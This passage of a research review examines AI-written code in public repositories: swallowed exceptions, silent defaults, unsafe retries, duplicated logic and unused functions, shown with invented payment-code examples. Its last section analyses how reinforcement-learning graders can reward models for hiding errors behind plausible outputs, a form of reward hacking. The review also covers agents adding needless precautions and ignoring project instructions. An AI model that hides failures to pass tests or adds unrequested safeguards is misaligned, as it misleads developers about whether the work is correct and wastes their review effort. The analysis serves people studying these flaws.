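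Fixes made after merging give some idea of what reviewers let through. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' would. The agents may have had different kinds of task, and the same agent wrote 69.6% of the fixes to its merged work, so developers may ask for more fixes when an agent can supply them easily. The comparison also covers only faults that somebody noticed, so it could miss a swallowed exception that leaves no record.

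## Error handling in public repositories: missing checks and hidden failures

Error-handling code runs only when something has already gone wrong, so tests seldom exercise it and reviewers seldom see it run. Developers' complaints about how models write this code seem to contradict each other. Some say that generated code leaves out checks it needs, while others say that it wraps everything in handlers that catch any error and carry on. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2025 post in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions".

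People also handle errors badly, so any figure for AI-written code needs a human figure beside it.

### Mishandled errors in human code

Yuan, Luo and colleagues studied 198 user-reported failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines (*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, 2014). They classed 48 as catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access to the system or lost their data.

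In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software had noticed a non-fatal error and signalled it, and then other code handled it wrongly. The figure for the remaining failures was 25%. This is how the catastrophic failures break down:

| What went wrong | Share |
|---|---|
| The handler ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| The handler caught too many kinds of error and shut the system down | 8% |
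| The handler contained an unfinished "TODO" | 2% |
| The handler had a fault that running it once would have exposed | 23% |
| The handler had a more complex fault | 34% |
| Error handling was not the cause | 8% |

In one case, the database HBase was splitting a large table when it deleted the records of the old section and then failed to create the new ones. The error handler only wrote a line to the log, so the data was lost. In another case, a handler in the file system HDFS was supposed to shut down a machine if its software version was wrong, but it also caught a brief communication error and shut down every storage machine in the cluster.

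Developers had checked for the error in all but one case, partly because Java won't compile code that ignores certain kinds of exception. So the presence of a handler is poor evidence that a program copes with the error. One HBase developer had left a handler empty except for a comment that the error would never happen, but it could happen when adding one to a very large timestamp made the number overflow.

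Yuan and colleagues also wrote a tool, Aspirator, that looks for the three simplest mistakes in the table. They ran it on nine systems with a total of 36,745 handlers, and it found 500 bugs and bad practices (about 1.4% of the handlers), along with 115 false alarms. The researchers reported 171 cases to developers, who confirmed or fixed 143 of them. Aspirator also found five empty handlers in its own code.

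The study started from failures, so it can't show how often error handling works as intended. Its five systems are also unlike most business software because they have to keep running when individual machines fail, whereas a refund function, for example, can usually be allowed to stop.

### Five ways to hide a failure

The code in this part is invented and belongs to the same payment system as the `refund` function.

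A swallowed exception can leave a program running on old information. Here, a service reloads its refund rules every hour:

```python
try:
    rules = load_rules("refunds.json")
except Exception:
    pass
```

Suppose a program loads a company's refund rules from a file, and its error handler silently discards any error. If somebody saves the file with a comma missing, the load fails and the old rules stay in force. The company may not find out until a customer gets a refund under a policy that ended last week. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar handler that Claude Code wrote for ArchiveBox, a tool that saves copies of web pages. It silently discarded any error in loading a page's metadata, and the project fixed it within hours.

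A function can also return success after a failure:

```python
def save_payout(payout):
    try:
        ledger.write(payout)
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Ledger write failed")
    return "ok"
```

The log entry is better than `pass`, but it helps only if somebody reads the log. The program that called `save_payout` still receives "ok" and continues as if the ledger were complete. Yuan and colleagues counted a handler that only logs an error as ignoring it, and the HBase data loss supports that classification.

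An ambiguous empty return uses one value for two different situations:

```python
def find_refund(request_id):
    try:
        return ledger.find(request_id)
    except LedgerError:
        return None
```

`None` can mean either that there has been no refund or that the ledger is down. If the payment code calls this function to avoid serving the same request twice, it will treat the request as new when the ledger is down and pay again.

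A silent default replaces a missing answer with a plausible one:

```python
def total_refunded(payment_id):
    try:
        return ledger.total_refunded(payment_id)
    except LedgerError:
        return Decimal("0")
```

Returning zero when this call to the ledger fails defeats even a correct refund limit, because a second refund of 60.00 on a payment of 100.00 will then go through. The zero looks unremarkable because it is the right value for most payments.

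The last pattern is a retry that repeats a payment:

```python
def pay(payment_id, amount):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return gateway.pay_out(payment_id, amount)
        except TimeoutError:
            continue
```

A timeout means no reply arrived in time, but the gateway may still have paid. If it paid on all three timed-out attempts, a customer owed 30.00 receives 90.00. The loop then ends and the function returns `None`, so the caller can't tell what happened. The usual remedy is to send the gateway an idempotency key, an identifier like `request_id` that stays the same on every attempt.

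Each of these patterns is harmless in some contexts. Zero is a reasonable default for a count of unread messages, and a program can safely retry an operation that only reads data. A scanner that searches for these patterns generally can't tell whether a match has financial consequences.

### AIRA's comparison of AI and human files

*AIRA* (AI-Induced Risk Audit; Parris, 2026) describes a scanner built to count patterns like these. The scanner has 15 checks for code that hides its own failures, 13 of them automatic, and they roughly cover the five patterns above.

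For the main comparison, Parris matched 955 files from AI agents' pull requests in the AIDev dataset, by language and size, with 955 files from pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The AI files averaged 0.435 severe findings each and the comparison files 0.242, a ratio of 1.80. An earlier pilot with 300 files in each group found a ratio of 1.32. The table gives severe findings per file for both the pilot and the main comparison.

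| Language | Pilot, AI | Pilot, human | Matched, AI | Matched, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.682 | 0.367 |
| Python | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.293 | 0.129 |
| TypeScript | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.319 | 0.224 |
| All | 0.267 | 0.203 | 0.435 | 0.242 |

The pilot's result depended heavily on one human-written TypeScript file, which contained 22 of the 32 severe findings in its group. Without that file, the human rate for TypeScript drops from 0.32 to 0.10, and the pilot's overall ratio rises from 1.3 to about 2.0. The pilot's human files also came from only 21 repositories. The matched comparison is much better, with human files from 279 repositories, but Parris gives no margin of error for its ratio, and that margin would be wide if the findings cluster in a few files.

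The size of the gap depends heavily on the kind of failure. These are the counts that Parris published for individual checks in the matched comparison:

| Check | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Broad or swallowed exceptions | 263 | 185 |
| Safety relaxed in some environments, such as test systems | 23 | 13 |
| Background tasks that nothing supervises | 80 | 96 |
| Degraded results presented as reliable | 43 | 45 |
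| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Ambiguous empty returns | 30 | 32 |

Exception handling is the only check on which the AI files did much worse than the human files. Fallbacks and ambiguous returns were about equally common in both groups, and human files did worse on background tasks. Parris did not publish counts for unsafe retries or for code that reports success after a failure, so the groups can't be compared on two of the most damaging patterns.

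The overall ratio of 1.80 probably doesn't reflect the checks where the two groups had similar results. When Parris scanned six company systems, AIRA rated every ambiguous return as medium severity and every fallback as low. If it rated them the same way here, neither could affect a count of severe findings. The published checks also don't account for all the extra severe findings in the AI files. Those files had 184 more than the human files, but only 88 more failures on the exception and environment checks combined. The rest must come from files with several findings each or from checks missing from the table.

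The sampling has problems too. Parris allowed at most four files per repository, but the 955 AI files came from 135 repositories, about seven each, so the limit can't have applied to them. A few projects that routinely catch every exception could therefore have a large effect on the AI figure. Parris also didn't match the files by purpose. Network code needs more error handlers than code that formats text, so if agents write more of the network code, they will have more handlers to get wrong.

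Attribution is uncertain in both groups. A file from an agent's pull request may include older human code, and some developers use AI without leaving a trace. Such mixing would normally make the two groups look more alike, so it probably didn't create the gap.

A more basic concern is that AIRA has a single author, who designed the checks to find the patterns expected if training rewards models for hiding failure. Parris acknowledges that a flagged pattern need not be a defect. The comparison is fair evidence that AI-written files contain more broad exception handlers than human-written ones, but it is weak evidence of how many more, and it does not support the wider claim that AI-written code hides failures of every kind more often.

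### Other counts

CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compared 320 AI-co-written pull requests with 150 that it treated as human-written. Gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI group. Most of these gaps were omissions of code such as null checks (tests for an absent value), early returns and exception logic.

CodeRabbit sells AI code review, and it counted the issues itself using its own classification system. It reports issues per pull request rather than per line, so the AI group would have more issues if its pull requests were longer. The AI group had more issues of nearly every kind, with 10.83 per pull request compared with 6.45, or about 1.7 times as many. The gap in error handling was therefore only slightly larger than the overall gap.

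Liu and colleagues ran code checkers on files before and after 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) made by five AI coding tools in 6,299 GitHub repositories. Broad exception handling was the most frequent problem that the commits introduced. All 41,374 cases were in Python, where they made up 14.9% of the issues. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of about 100 issues of all kinds and judged 85.9% to be real.

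The number of broad handlers is high, but Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group, so it doesn't establish whether people would have written fewer. About 91% of the commits introduced no detectable issue of any kind. The rule is also mainly about how much a handler catches, and a handler that catches every exception can still report the error properly.

Comparisons with human code don't always favour people. Improta and colleagues compared paired functions and found that exception-handling defects were among the most frequent in the human Python code, while the models' defects were mostly simpler. This probably has to do with the task, since the models wrote one short function at a time, which left few places to mishandle an error. An agent working in a real repository has to deal with files, networks and databases that can fail.

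Agents also seem to follow a project's existing habits to a fair extent. Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, compared 4,550 agent pull requests with 3,276 human ones from the same 81 projects, which removes many of the differences between projects that affect AIRA. In 58.4% of projects, agents and people placed nearly the same share of their log messages inside exception-handling blocks, and in 53.2% they used error-level messages about equally often. This is some evidence against the idea that agents treat errors wholly differently from people, although a log message doesn't show that the code then handled the error correctly.

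Written instructions had little visible effect on logging. For 36 of the agents' pull requests, the project's instruction file included a request for log messages, and the agents complied in only three. They may not have seen the file in every case.

The share of handlers that are faulty would be a better measure than any of these. AIRA's figure is per file, CodeRabbit's is per pull request, and Liu and colleagues give a share of all issues. An agent that wrote twice as many handlers as a person, with the same share faulty, would look worse on all three. Aspirator's 1.4% is a share of handlers, but it covers only human-written code from before 2015, and the tool deliberately skipped some exceptions that rarely matter.

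### Too few checks and too many handlers

The two complaints are compatible, because a catch-all handler takes less knowledge to write than a useful check. A programmer can put `except Exception` around a call without knowing what the call does, but a useful check requires knowing which errors the gateway can raise, whether retrying is safe, and what the rest of the system will do with the result. A model without this information can easily leave out the check and add the handler, as in the `refund` function.

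A catch-all handler can also hide a missing check. Suppose a refund request arrives without a currency. The code should reject it, but nobody wrote that check, so looking up the currency raises an exception. The handler catches the exception and substitutes euros. Reviewers could correctly describe this code either as too defensive or as failing to validate its input.

*Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code* (2025) supports this explanation, though only indirectly. It found that several models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, often raised a generic exception where a specific one would have been better. It suggests that choosing the specific one takes a broader understanding of the application than a model may be able to infer. Generic exceptions also spread the problem, because a caller that receives one has little choice but to catch everything. *CatchAll* (2026),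 a system that generates Java exception handlers, addresses the lack of context directly by using knowledge of the surrounding repository.

Luo and colleagues tested whether agents use such knowledge when they have it. They wrote 200 pairs of coding tasks. The tasks in each pair differed by one fact, which made a precaution unnecessary. For example, the repository might show that calls always run one at a time, so code to stop them colliding would be pointless. Eight models attempted each task three times, and a model judge looked for precautions that the fact had made unnecessary. The judge agreed with human labels in 96.5% of a test sample.

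Even with the fact present, agents took unnecessary precautions in 11.2% of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 58.7% (Claude Opus 5). How much they responded to the fact depended on its type:

| What the fact established | Unneeded precaution, fact absent | Unneeded precaution, fact present |
|---|---|---|
| The failure could not happen | 39.2% | 30.2% |
| Somebody or something else was responsible for it | 21.8% | 20.9% |
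| The user had said how much checking to do | 78.5% | 26.4% |
| The user had accepted the risk | 54.0% | 19.3% |

Facts of the last two types were in the user's instructions, and agents mostly acted on them. Facts of the first two types were mostly in the repository and made much less difference. So part of the problem may be that agents don't apply what the surrounding code shows, even when they can read it. These percentages are not rates of bad exception handling, though, because Luo and colleagues counted backups and repeated test runs as well as guards and fallbacks. They also didn't measure how often agents omitted a precaution that the task needed.

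The extra precautions rarely affected the test results, since 92.7% of the runs that contained them still passed. But developers would have accepted only 38% of those outputs as they were, compared with 78% of the outputs without the precautions.

Counts of excess defensive code depend on how researchers define excess. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) uses a model to explain why some working patches are longer than the reference patch, and one of the reasons the model can choose is "overly defensive". The instructions tell the model to assume that the reference patch is the minimal, optimal solution, so an extra check for a missing value counts as unnecessary whenever the original developer left it out. Sometimes the check will be unnecessary, but Cognition's audit of merged changes found that approved human code frequently mishandles edge cases too.

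Missing checks are easier to demonstrate than hidden failures, because the program can crash. Nogueira and colleagues studied programs that failed to compile or crashed, and observed that the generated code often lacked basic input validation or memory-safety checks. These were contest programs, which use few outside services that can fail, so a model has little reason to write a catch-all handler. In a payment system, missing checks and catch-all handlers that hide failures are likely to appear in the same function.

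### Handlers that no test runs

Tests rarely run the error-handling code that agents write. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026) ran the full test suites of 44 projects on agents' merged pull requests and recorded which new lines the tests executed.

| Kind of line | Never executed, Python | Never executed, Java |
|---|---|---|
| Exception handling (try and catch) | 81.0% | 86.0% |
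| Raising an exception | 82.3% | 67.5% |
| Assigning a value | 63.1% | 16.1% |

The difference is much larger in Java, but the Java figure for exception handling comes from only 43 lines. The Python figure comes from 1,356 lines, and the Python tests also missed most of the ordinary code. The study has no human comparison group, and people neglect these tests too. In 23% of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues examined, running the faulty handler once would have exposed the mistake.

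Yuan and colleagues recommend starting from the error handler and working backwards to a test that triggers it. In the payment system, a tester could replace the ledger with a fake one that always raises an error, request a refund, and check that no money moves and that the caller doesn't get "ok". To catch the repeated payment, the tester would need a fake gateway that pays and then times out.

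## Duplicated logic and unused functions in public repositories

Duplicated logic and unused functions rarely make a test fail, so researchers have to look for them by comparing new code with the rest of the project. Most have used AIDev, the dataset also used in the studies of rejected pull requests. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 pull requests, including a curated set of 33,596 from the more popular projects. The agents that wrote them date from 2025, so percentages based on this dataset may not hold for current models.

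### Four types of clone

Researchers call duplicated pieces of code "clones", and *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) lists the usual four types. The last column of the table below illustrates each one with `refundable_balance`, the helper that subtracts earlier refunds from the amount captured.

| Type | What may differ | A clone of `refundable_balance` |
|---|---|---|
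| 1 | Comments, spacing and layout | The same function with another comment |
| 2 | Also names, types and fixed values | `payment` becomes `p` |
| 3 | Also some of the statements | An extra line logs the balance |
| 4 | The whole structure, but not the behaviour | A loop subtracts the refunds one by one |

A Type 4 clone could look like this:

```python
def amount_left(p):
    left = p.captured
    for entry in ledger.refunds(p.id):
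        left -= entry.amount
    return left
```

A detector can find Type 1 and Type 2 clones by ignoring comments, replacing every name with a placeholder and looking for matching sequences. That doesn't work here, because the original is a single subtraction and the clone is a loop. Analysing what the code does isn't a complete solution either. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) points out that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same.

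In *An ensemble learning approach for software semantic clone detection* (2020), the detector SourcererCC did well on Type 1 and 2 clones and very poorly on Types 3 and 4. Detectors based on machine learning did much better, but the paper's own method still missed clones that used different data structures, because its training data contained too few of them. *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (2021) reports a harsher test, in which a tool rewrote code to challenge detectors without changing the code's behaviour. Four traditional detectors found about 5% of those clones on average.

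The strict definition of Type 4 also excludes some dangerous duplicates. The two rounding routines in the refund example round some ties differently, so a perfect Type 4 detector would not report them. Some researchers require only similar, not identical, behaviour, which is better for finding such duplicates but makes it harder to say what counts as a clone.

### How much agents duplicate

Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured redundancy in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a Python framework for building AI agents. For each pull request, they listed the functions already in the project and the functions that the change added, leaving out any that it had only moved or renamed. A model then turned each function into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for functions with similar meanings. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the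 same direction, with 1 meaning the same direction. The score for a pull request is:

> redundancy = highest cosine similarity between any new function and any existing one

Huang and colleagues measured a pull request's redundancy by its most duplicated new function, because one badly duplicated function is enough to cause trouble later. If a pull request adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, its redundancy is 0.9.

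The average resemblance score was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people, a ratio of 1.87. Because the score measures resemblance, it does not mean that 29% of the agents' code was redundant. Two functions that save different kinds of record, for example, may resemble each other for good reason.

The averages are also surprisingly low for the best match in a whole project, perhaps because many pull requests added no functions and counted as zero. Huang and colleagues don't say how they scored such cases. If half of the agents' pull requests and a quarter of the human ones added a function, and the closest match always scored 0.6, the averages would be 0.30 and 0.15. These are close to the published figures, even though the new functions in this example are equally redundant in both groups. A pull request that adds many functions also has more chances of a high score.

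For these reasons, and because the figures come from one project, the ratio of 1.87 is weak evidence of how much more code agents duplicate. The claim that they duplicate more is more believable, because agents in the RepoReuse experiment often rewrote functions they had just read.

Huang and colleagues expected agents to produce mainly Type 4 clones, reasoning that people copy and paste while models generate code from probabilities. But *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites earlier work in which commercial code generators also produced Type 1 and Type 2 clones. An ordinary clone detector is therefore worth running on agents' code, although a clean result doesn't rule out duplicates.

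### Whether reviewers notice

Reviewers were no more negative about the agents' code than about human code. Huang and colleagues used an emotion-labelling model to classify review comments from a set of 3,858 pull requests in popular Python projects. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad, while comments on human ones more often showed anger, disgust, fear or surprise. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents' code looks plausible enough to make reviewers less vigilant.

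That may be true, but tone is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers check code. A reviewer can politely ask an agent to use an existing function, and may see little point in getting angry with a program. The researchers also didn't check whether the highly redundant pull requests were the ones that got friendly comments.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often review comments mention existing code outside the change. A program identified these comments by comparing the names in them with the contents of each repository. In one, a reviewer told an agent that another function, in a file the agent hadn't touched, was the more common choice. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, 6.5% mentioned such code. The true share is probably higher, because the program misses many references.

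Reviewers made these comments about existing code more often in larger projects, whether an agent or a person had written the new code, and Farrag found no robust difference specific to agents. If agents duplicated nearly twice as much as people and reviewers usually noticed, agents would probably get clearly more of these comments. Either the excess duplication is smaller than Huang and colleagues' ratio suggests, or reviewers miss much of it.

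### Repeated text and unused parameters in merged fixes

Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, examined 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents in Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a tool that checks code without executing it, on each project before and after the merge and counted the new issues. The fixes introduced 212 cases of repeated string literals (the same text written out in several places) and 114 unused parameters.

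A repeated literal is small-scale duplication, but it can cause a fault. Suppose a payment system has the status "refund_pending" typed in four places, and somebody renames it in three of them. The fourth will still check for a status that no longer exists. The count of unused parameters doesn't separate harmless leftovers from cases like `request_id` in the refund function.

The number of issues depended heavily on how much code the agents changed. OpenAI Codex introduced the most issues, 456, but it also wrote 949 of the 1,210 fixes. The agents did not differ by a statistically significant amount in issues per thousand changed lines. A single pull request can also distort the totals. Cursor's 40 fixes introduced 331 issues, 233 of them in one pull request. Cursor also accounted for 75 of the 114 unused parameters.

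Cynthia and colleagues describe quality issues as frequent, but 1,020 of the fixes (84%) introduced none that SonarQube could detect. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether agents do worse than people. Even if each line is as good as before, maintainers would have three times as many issues to deal with if agents tripled the amount of new code.

Duplicated lines stayed below 3% for every agent. This is only mildly reassuring, because SonarQube finds duplicates by comparing text and would miss a clone like `amount_left`.

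### Functions that developers delete before merging

If an agent writes a function that the project doesn't need, somebody may remove it during review. In *What to Cut?*, Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues (2026) tracked 12,343 functions that agents had added in 1,664 merged Python pull requests. Developers or agents deleted 323 of them (2.6%) between opening and merging. But about three quarters of the pull requests were merged without revisions, so none of their functions could have been deleted. In the revised pull requests, 9.9% of the 3,257 functions were deleted, 6.0% individually and 3.9% along with a whole file.

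Deletion is only a rough sign that a function was unnecessary. A developer may delete a useful function because the requirements changed or the design needed a different function. An unnecessary function can also survive because nobody notices it, and the study doesn't count deletions after merging. A program may also need a function that nothing calls yet, as with `refundable_balance`.

It is also hard to tell from a function's own text whether the project needs it. Watanabe and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict which functions would be deleted, and it identified only 2.6% of those that were. It predicted that one deleted function would survive because the code was readable and followed good practice, but well-written code can still be unnecessary. The researchers' prediction model, which used features such as length and complexity, found 82.5% of the deleted functions, but only about one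 in twenty of the functions it flagged had been deleted. None of its 23 features recorded whether any other code called the function.

No published study seems to count directly how many of the functions that agents add have no caller. Such a count is difficult because a function may look unused when a web framework calls it without the project's code naming it, or when it exists for a library's outside users. A function that only its own tests call would also look used, even if the program never needs it. A useful study would list the new functions without callers outside the tests, check a sample by hand, and do the same for human pull requests in the same projects.

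### When a fix reaches only one copy

Duplicated logic can cause errors when a rule changes. Suppose the repaired `refund` function uses `refundable_balance`, while a newer feature for cancelling orders uses `amount_left`. The company then has to account for chargebacks, in which a customer's bank takes back a disputed payment. A programmer changes `refundable_balance` to subtract them and tests the change.

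Suppose a customer who paid 100.00 gets 60.00 back through a chargeback. The corrected function returns 40.00, but `amount_left` still returns 100.00. If the customer then cancels the order, the company refunds 100.00 and overpays by 60.00. The old tests of `amount_left` still pass because none of them involves a chargeback. Searching the codebase for `refundable_balance` or `total_refunded` wouldn't find the second copy, which contains neither name. Searching for `captured` would, but the programmer would also have to read every other use of that field.

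Coding agents vary widely in how well they fix bugs that need changes in several places. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on 404 such bugs, counting a bug as repaired if all the tests passed. Qwen Code repaired 27.0% of them and Claude Code 92.8%. Success rates fell as the necessary edits became less alike and more scattered.

Even Claude Code's 92.8% may include incomplete repairs. Codex had the highest rate of editing every file that the developers had changed, at 75.3% of the bugs. Claude Code can't have exceeded that, so for at least 17.5% of the bugs its patch passed all the tests but left at least one of those files unedited. Some of these patches were probably valid alternatives, but others may have left a fault that no test covered. The agents could also see from failing tests that a bug remained, whereas an outdated copy of a refund rule may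 not cause any test to fail.

Pan and colleagues describe an agent that made a fix in too few places. It had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, where some older names no longer exist. The developers had defined replacements once for the whole file, but the agent changed only the lines the task exercised. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next, but 8 of 10 tests failed on the third because later code relied on the shared definitions. The case is somewhat artificial, because that later code came from the developers' version of the project. Somebody working on the agent's version would probably have noticed the missing names sooner.

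### Knight Capital and the code that nobody used

The best-known loss involving unused code happened in human-written software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm. The software took customers' orders and filled them by sending smaller orders to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left the code in place.

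A counter had stopped Power Peg once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012, Knight introduced a feature meant to replace the old code and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.

On 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. The server sent millions of orders to the market in response to 212 customer orders. Knight traded more than 397 million shares in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had lacked adequate safeguards. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

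The unused code caused the loss only in combination with the reused setting, the incomplete installation and the lack of any automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. Knight's systems sent 97 emails mentioning "Power Peg disabled" before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

The case shows that unused code can become more dangerous with age, because programmers change the code around it and have no reason to retest it. Rules for certified software restrict dead code partly for this reason. The case is not evidence about how AI writes code, but coding agents could also cause this kind of failure, since an agent looking for code to reuse may find an abandoned function and call it.

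### Does duplication still matter if agents maintain the code?

Duplicated code has traditionally been hard to maintain because people have to find and update every copy. An agent can search a codebase in seconds and edit forty files with little extra work, so it is reasonable to ask whether the advice to avoid duplication still applies. Duplication also has an advantage, because changing one copy can't break the features that depend on another.

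The best support for this view is Pan and colleagues' finding that agents did no worse starting from their own code than from the developers', once their own code passed the earlier tests. When agents succeeded from both starting points, they used only about 3% more tokens on their own code. The researchers also measured six properties of the agents' changes, including extra lines and complexity, and none predicted when the agent's own code would lead to a failure. However, that analysis included only 36 such failures, and duplication was not one of the six properties.

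Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, got a less favourable result. They took tasks from four benchmarks, emptied some of the functions involved and had an agent rewrite them. The new versions had to pass the tests of existing behaviour. An agent then attempted the original task on both the human-written and agent-written versions. Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. They did better in three and equally well in one.

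Here too, the length and complexity of the starting code did not explain the failures. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code validated input or handled errors, for example by returning a default value where the human version raised an error. With such changes, the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed were 1.83 times as high. The two experiments had conflicting results on whether code that passes its tests is a safe base for further work, possibly because they used different models and tasks. But both suggest that differences in behaviour affect the next agent more than untidiness does.

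The argument that agents make maintenance cheap assumes that an agent will find both copies of a duplicated rule, but neither experiment tests this by planting two copies and asking an agent to change the rule. An agent can find Type 1 and Type 2 copies with a text search, but to find a Type 4 copy it has to suspect that one exists and recognise it by what it does. Worrying less about duplication is reasonable when tests check every copy against the same rule, but the old advice against duplication still holds for a refund limit without such tests.

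The argument also assumes that agents do the maintenance. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 open-source projects for about a year. Later commits changed or removed agent-written and human-written lines at about the same overall rate, but corrective changes affected agents' lines at a 49% higher rate (95% interval 5% to 112%). After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human-written lines.

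*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) did not find this excess. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, and the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely. The two studies measure different things, since a bug fix can alter lines that weren't themselves faulty, and neither isolates duplicated code.

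In the projects Xia and Miller studied, people still made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' code. Someone who fixes one function may never have read the rest of the agent's code, and so may not know that a second copy needs the same fix.

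## Why models write code this way: explanations and training experiments

There are four main explanations for why models hide errors, miss requirements and repeat existing code. Training may reward code that merely gets past a grader. Models may imitate careless public code, agents may see too little of the codebase, and requests may leave requirements out. The right remedy depends on the cause, because a clearer request won't do much if the model has learned to hide errors, and training can't supply a business rule that nobody wrote down.

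### The incentive to hide an error

Developers of coding models rely heavily on reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well. The grader is usually a set of hidden tests. In the simplest scheme, an attempt earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise.

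Suppose the task is to write `total_refunded`, which adds up the earlier refunds on a payment, and the program can't reach the ledger from the sandbox where the tests run. Code that raises an error fails the test and earns 0. Code that returns a made-up zero passes if the payment in the test happens to have no earlier refunds. If the probability of this is *q*, the expected rewards are:

> raising an error: 0
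>
> returning the default: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = *q*

The default is never worse, and it is better whenever *q* is above zero. Now suppose the grader subtracts a penalty *λ* for a silent wrong answer. The default's expected reward becomes *q* − (1 − *q*)*λ*, so raising an error is better when:

> *λ* > *q* / (1 − *q*)

The penalty has to exceed 0.11 if the default passes 10% of the time, 1 if it passes half the time, and 9 if it passes 90% of the time. For a payment company that needs a hundred correct transactions to recover one overpayment, a realistic penalty would be 100. A guess would then be worthwhile only if it were right more than 99% of the time.

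Some published rewards score a wrong answer above a crash even when *q* is zero. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write fast programs. A crash earned 0.05, a wrong output 0.10, and a correct program at least 0.15. Such a scale is useful early in training, when most attempts fail, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts with equal scores. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives partial credit for similar reasons. But under the *RLPF* reward, a program that catches its own crash and prints something wrong earns twice as much as one that stops. Jing and colleagues were studying speed, so their results don't show whether the trained model hid more errors.

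The derivation applies when a test triggers the failure and expects a value. If the test requires an error, as a good test of the refund limit would, code that hides the error gets no reward. If no test makes the ledger fail, careful and careless code get the same reward, so the reward does not push the model away from whatever habit it already had. This is probably the usual case, because test suites seldom run error handlers.

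*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) found that runs with unnecessary precautions, such as rerunning a test on unchanged code, succeeded as often as runs without them, so a reward for success could not discourage the precautions. Training the model directly on the choices where the precautions began worked better than two standard methods and cut the median run from 143 to 90 seconds.

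### The Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis

Developers suspected that RL was the cause before anyone had tested the idea. In his post describing models as afraid of exceptions, Karpathy (2025) blamed RL and asked for "improved rewards in cases of exceptions", but this was an informed opinion rather than evidence.

Parris developed a similar idea into the Reward-Shaped Failure Hypothesis, which covers human graders as well as tests. People who rate a model's code penalise crashes heavily, but may not notice when a plausible result is wrong. The hypothesis is that, over many rounds of training, this difference pushes models towards code that looks correct in the conditions evaluators are likely to check.

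The evidence for the hypothesis is only correlational. AIRA's counts fit it for broad exception handlers but not for ambiguous returns or scattered fallbacks. Parris also had a language model audit code that the AIRA scanner had flagged. In two files, the model marked as passed every check that the scanner had marked as failed, seven in one file and eight in the other. Parris interprets this as the same tendency to suppress failure, but the model may have missed the patterns or classified them as harmless in context.

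*AI coding assistants are getting worse* (hapticpaper, 2026) summarises an article by Jamie Twiss, which describes a shift from obvious failures to code that runs cleanly but is subtly wrong. In a small test, Twiss asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix code that referred to a column missing from the data. No edit to the code could supply the column, so the useful response was to report the problem. Older versions tended to do that or add checks. Comparing old and new versions can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, though, because successive models also differ in size, data and instructions.

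Researchers have yet to run a controlled comparison of a model before and after training on human feedback. Parris lists this comparison as a next step. Both versions would write code for the same tasks, including some in which a file or database fails, and researchers would measure the share of error handlers that hide the failure.

### Before and after training with stricter tests

Two experiments by Surge AI, a company that builds training tasks, compare models before and after RL. Both began with a model that had already been trained, so they test the effect of more RL with demanding graders and can't establish whether Parris's hypothesis is correct.

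Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks. The reward was:

> the share of requested checks that pass, or 0 if any test of existing behaviour fails

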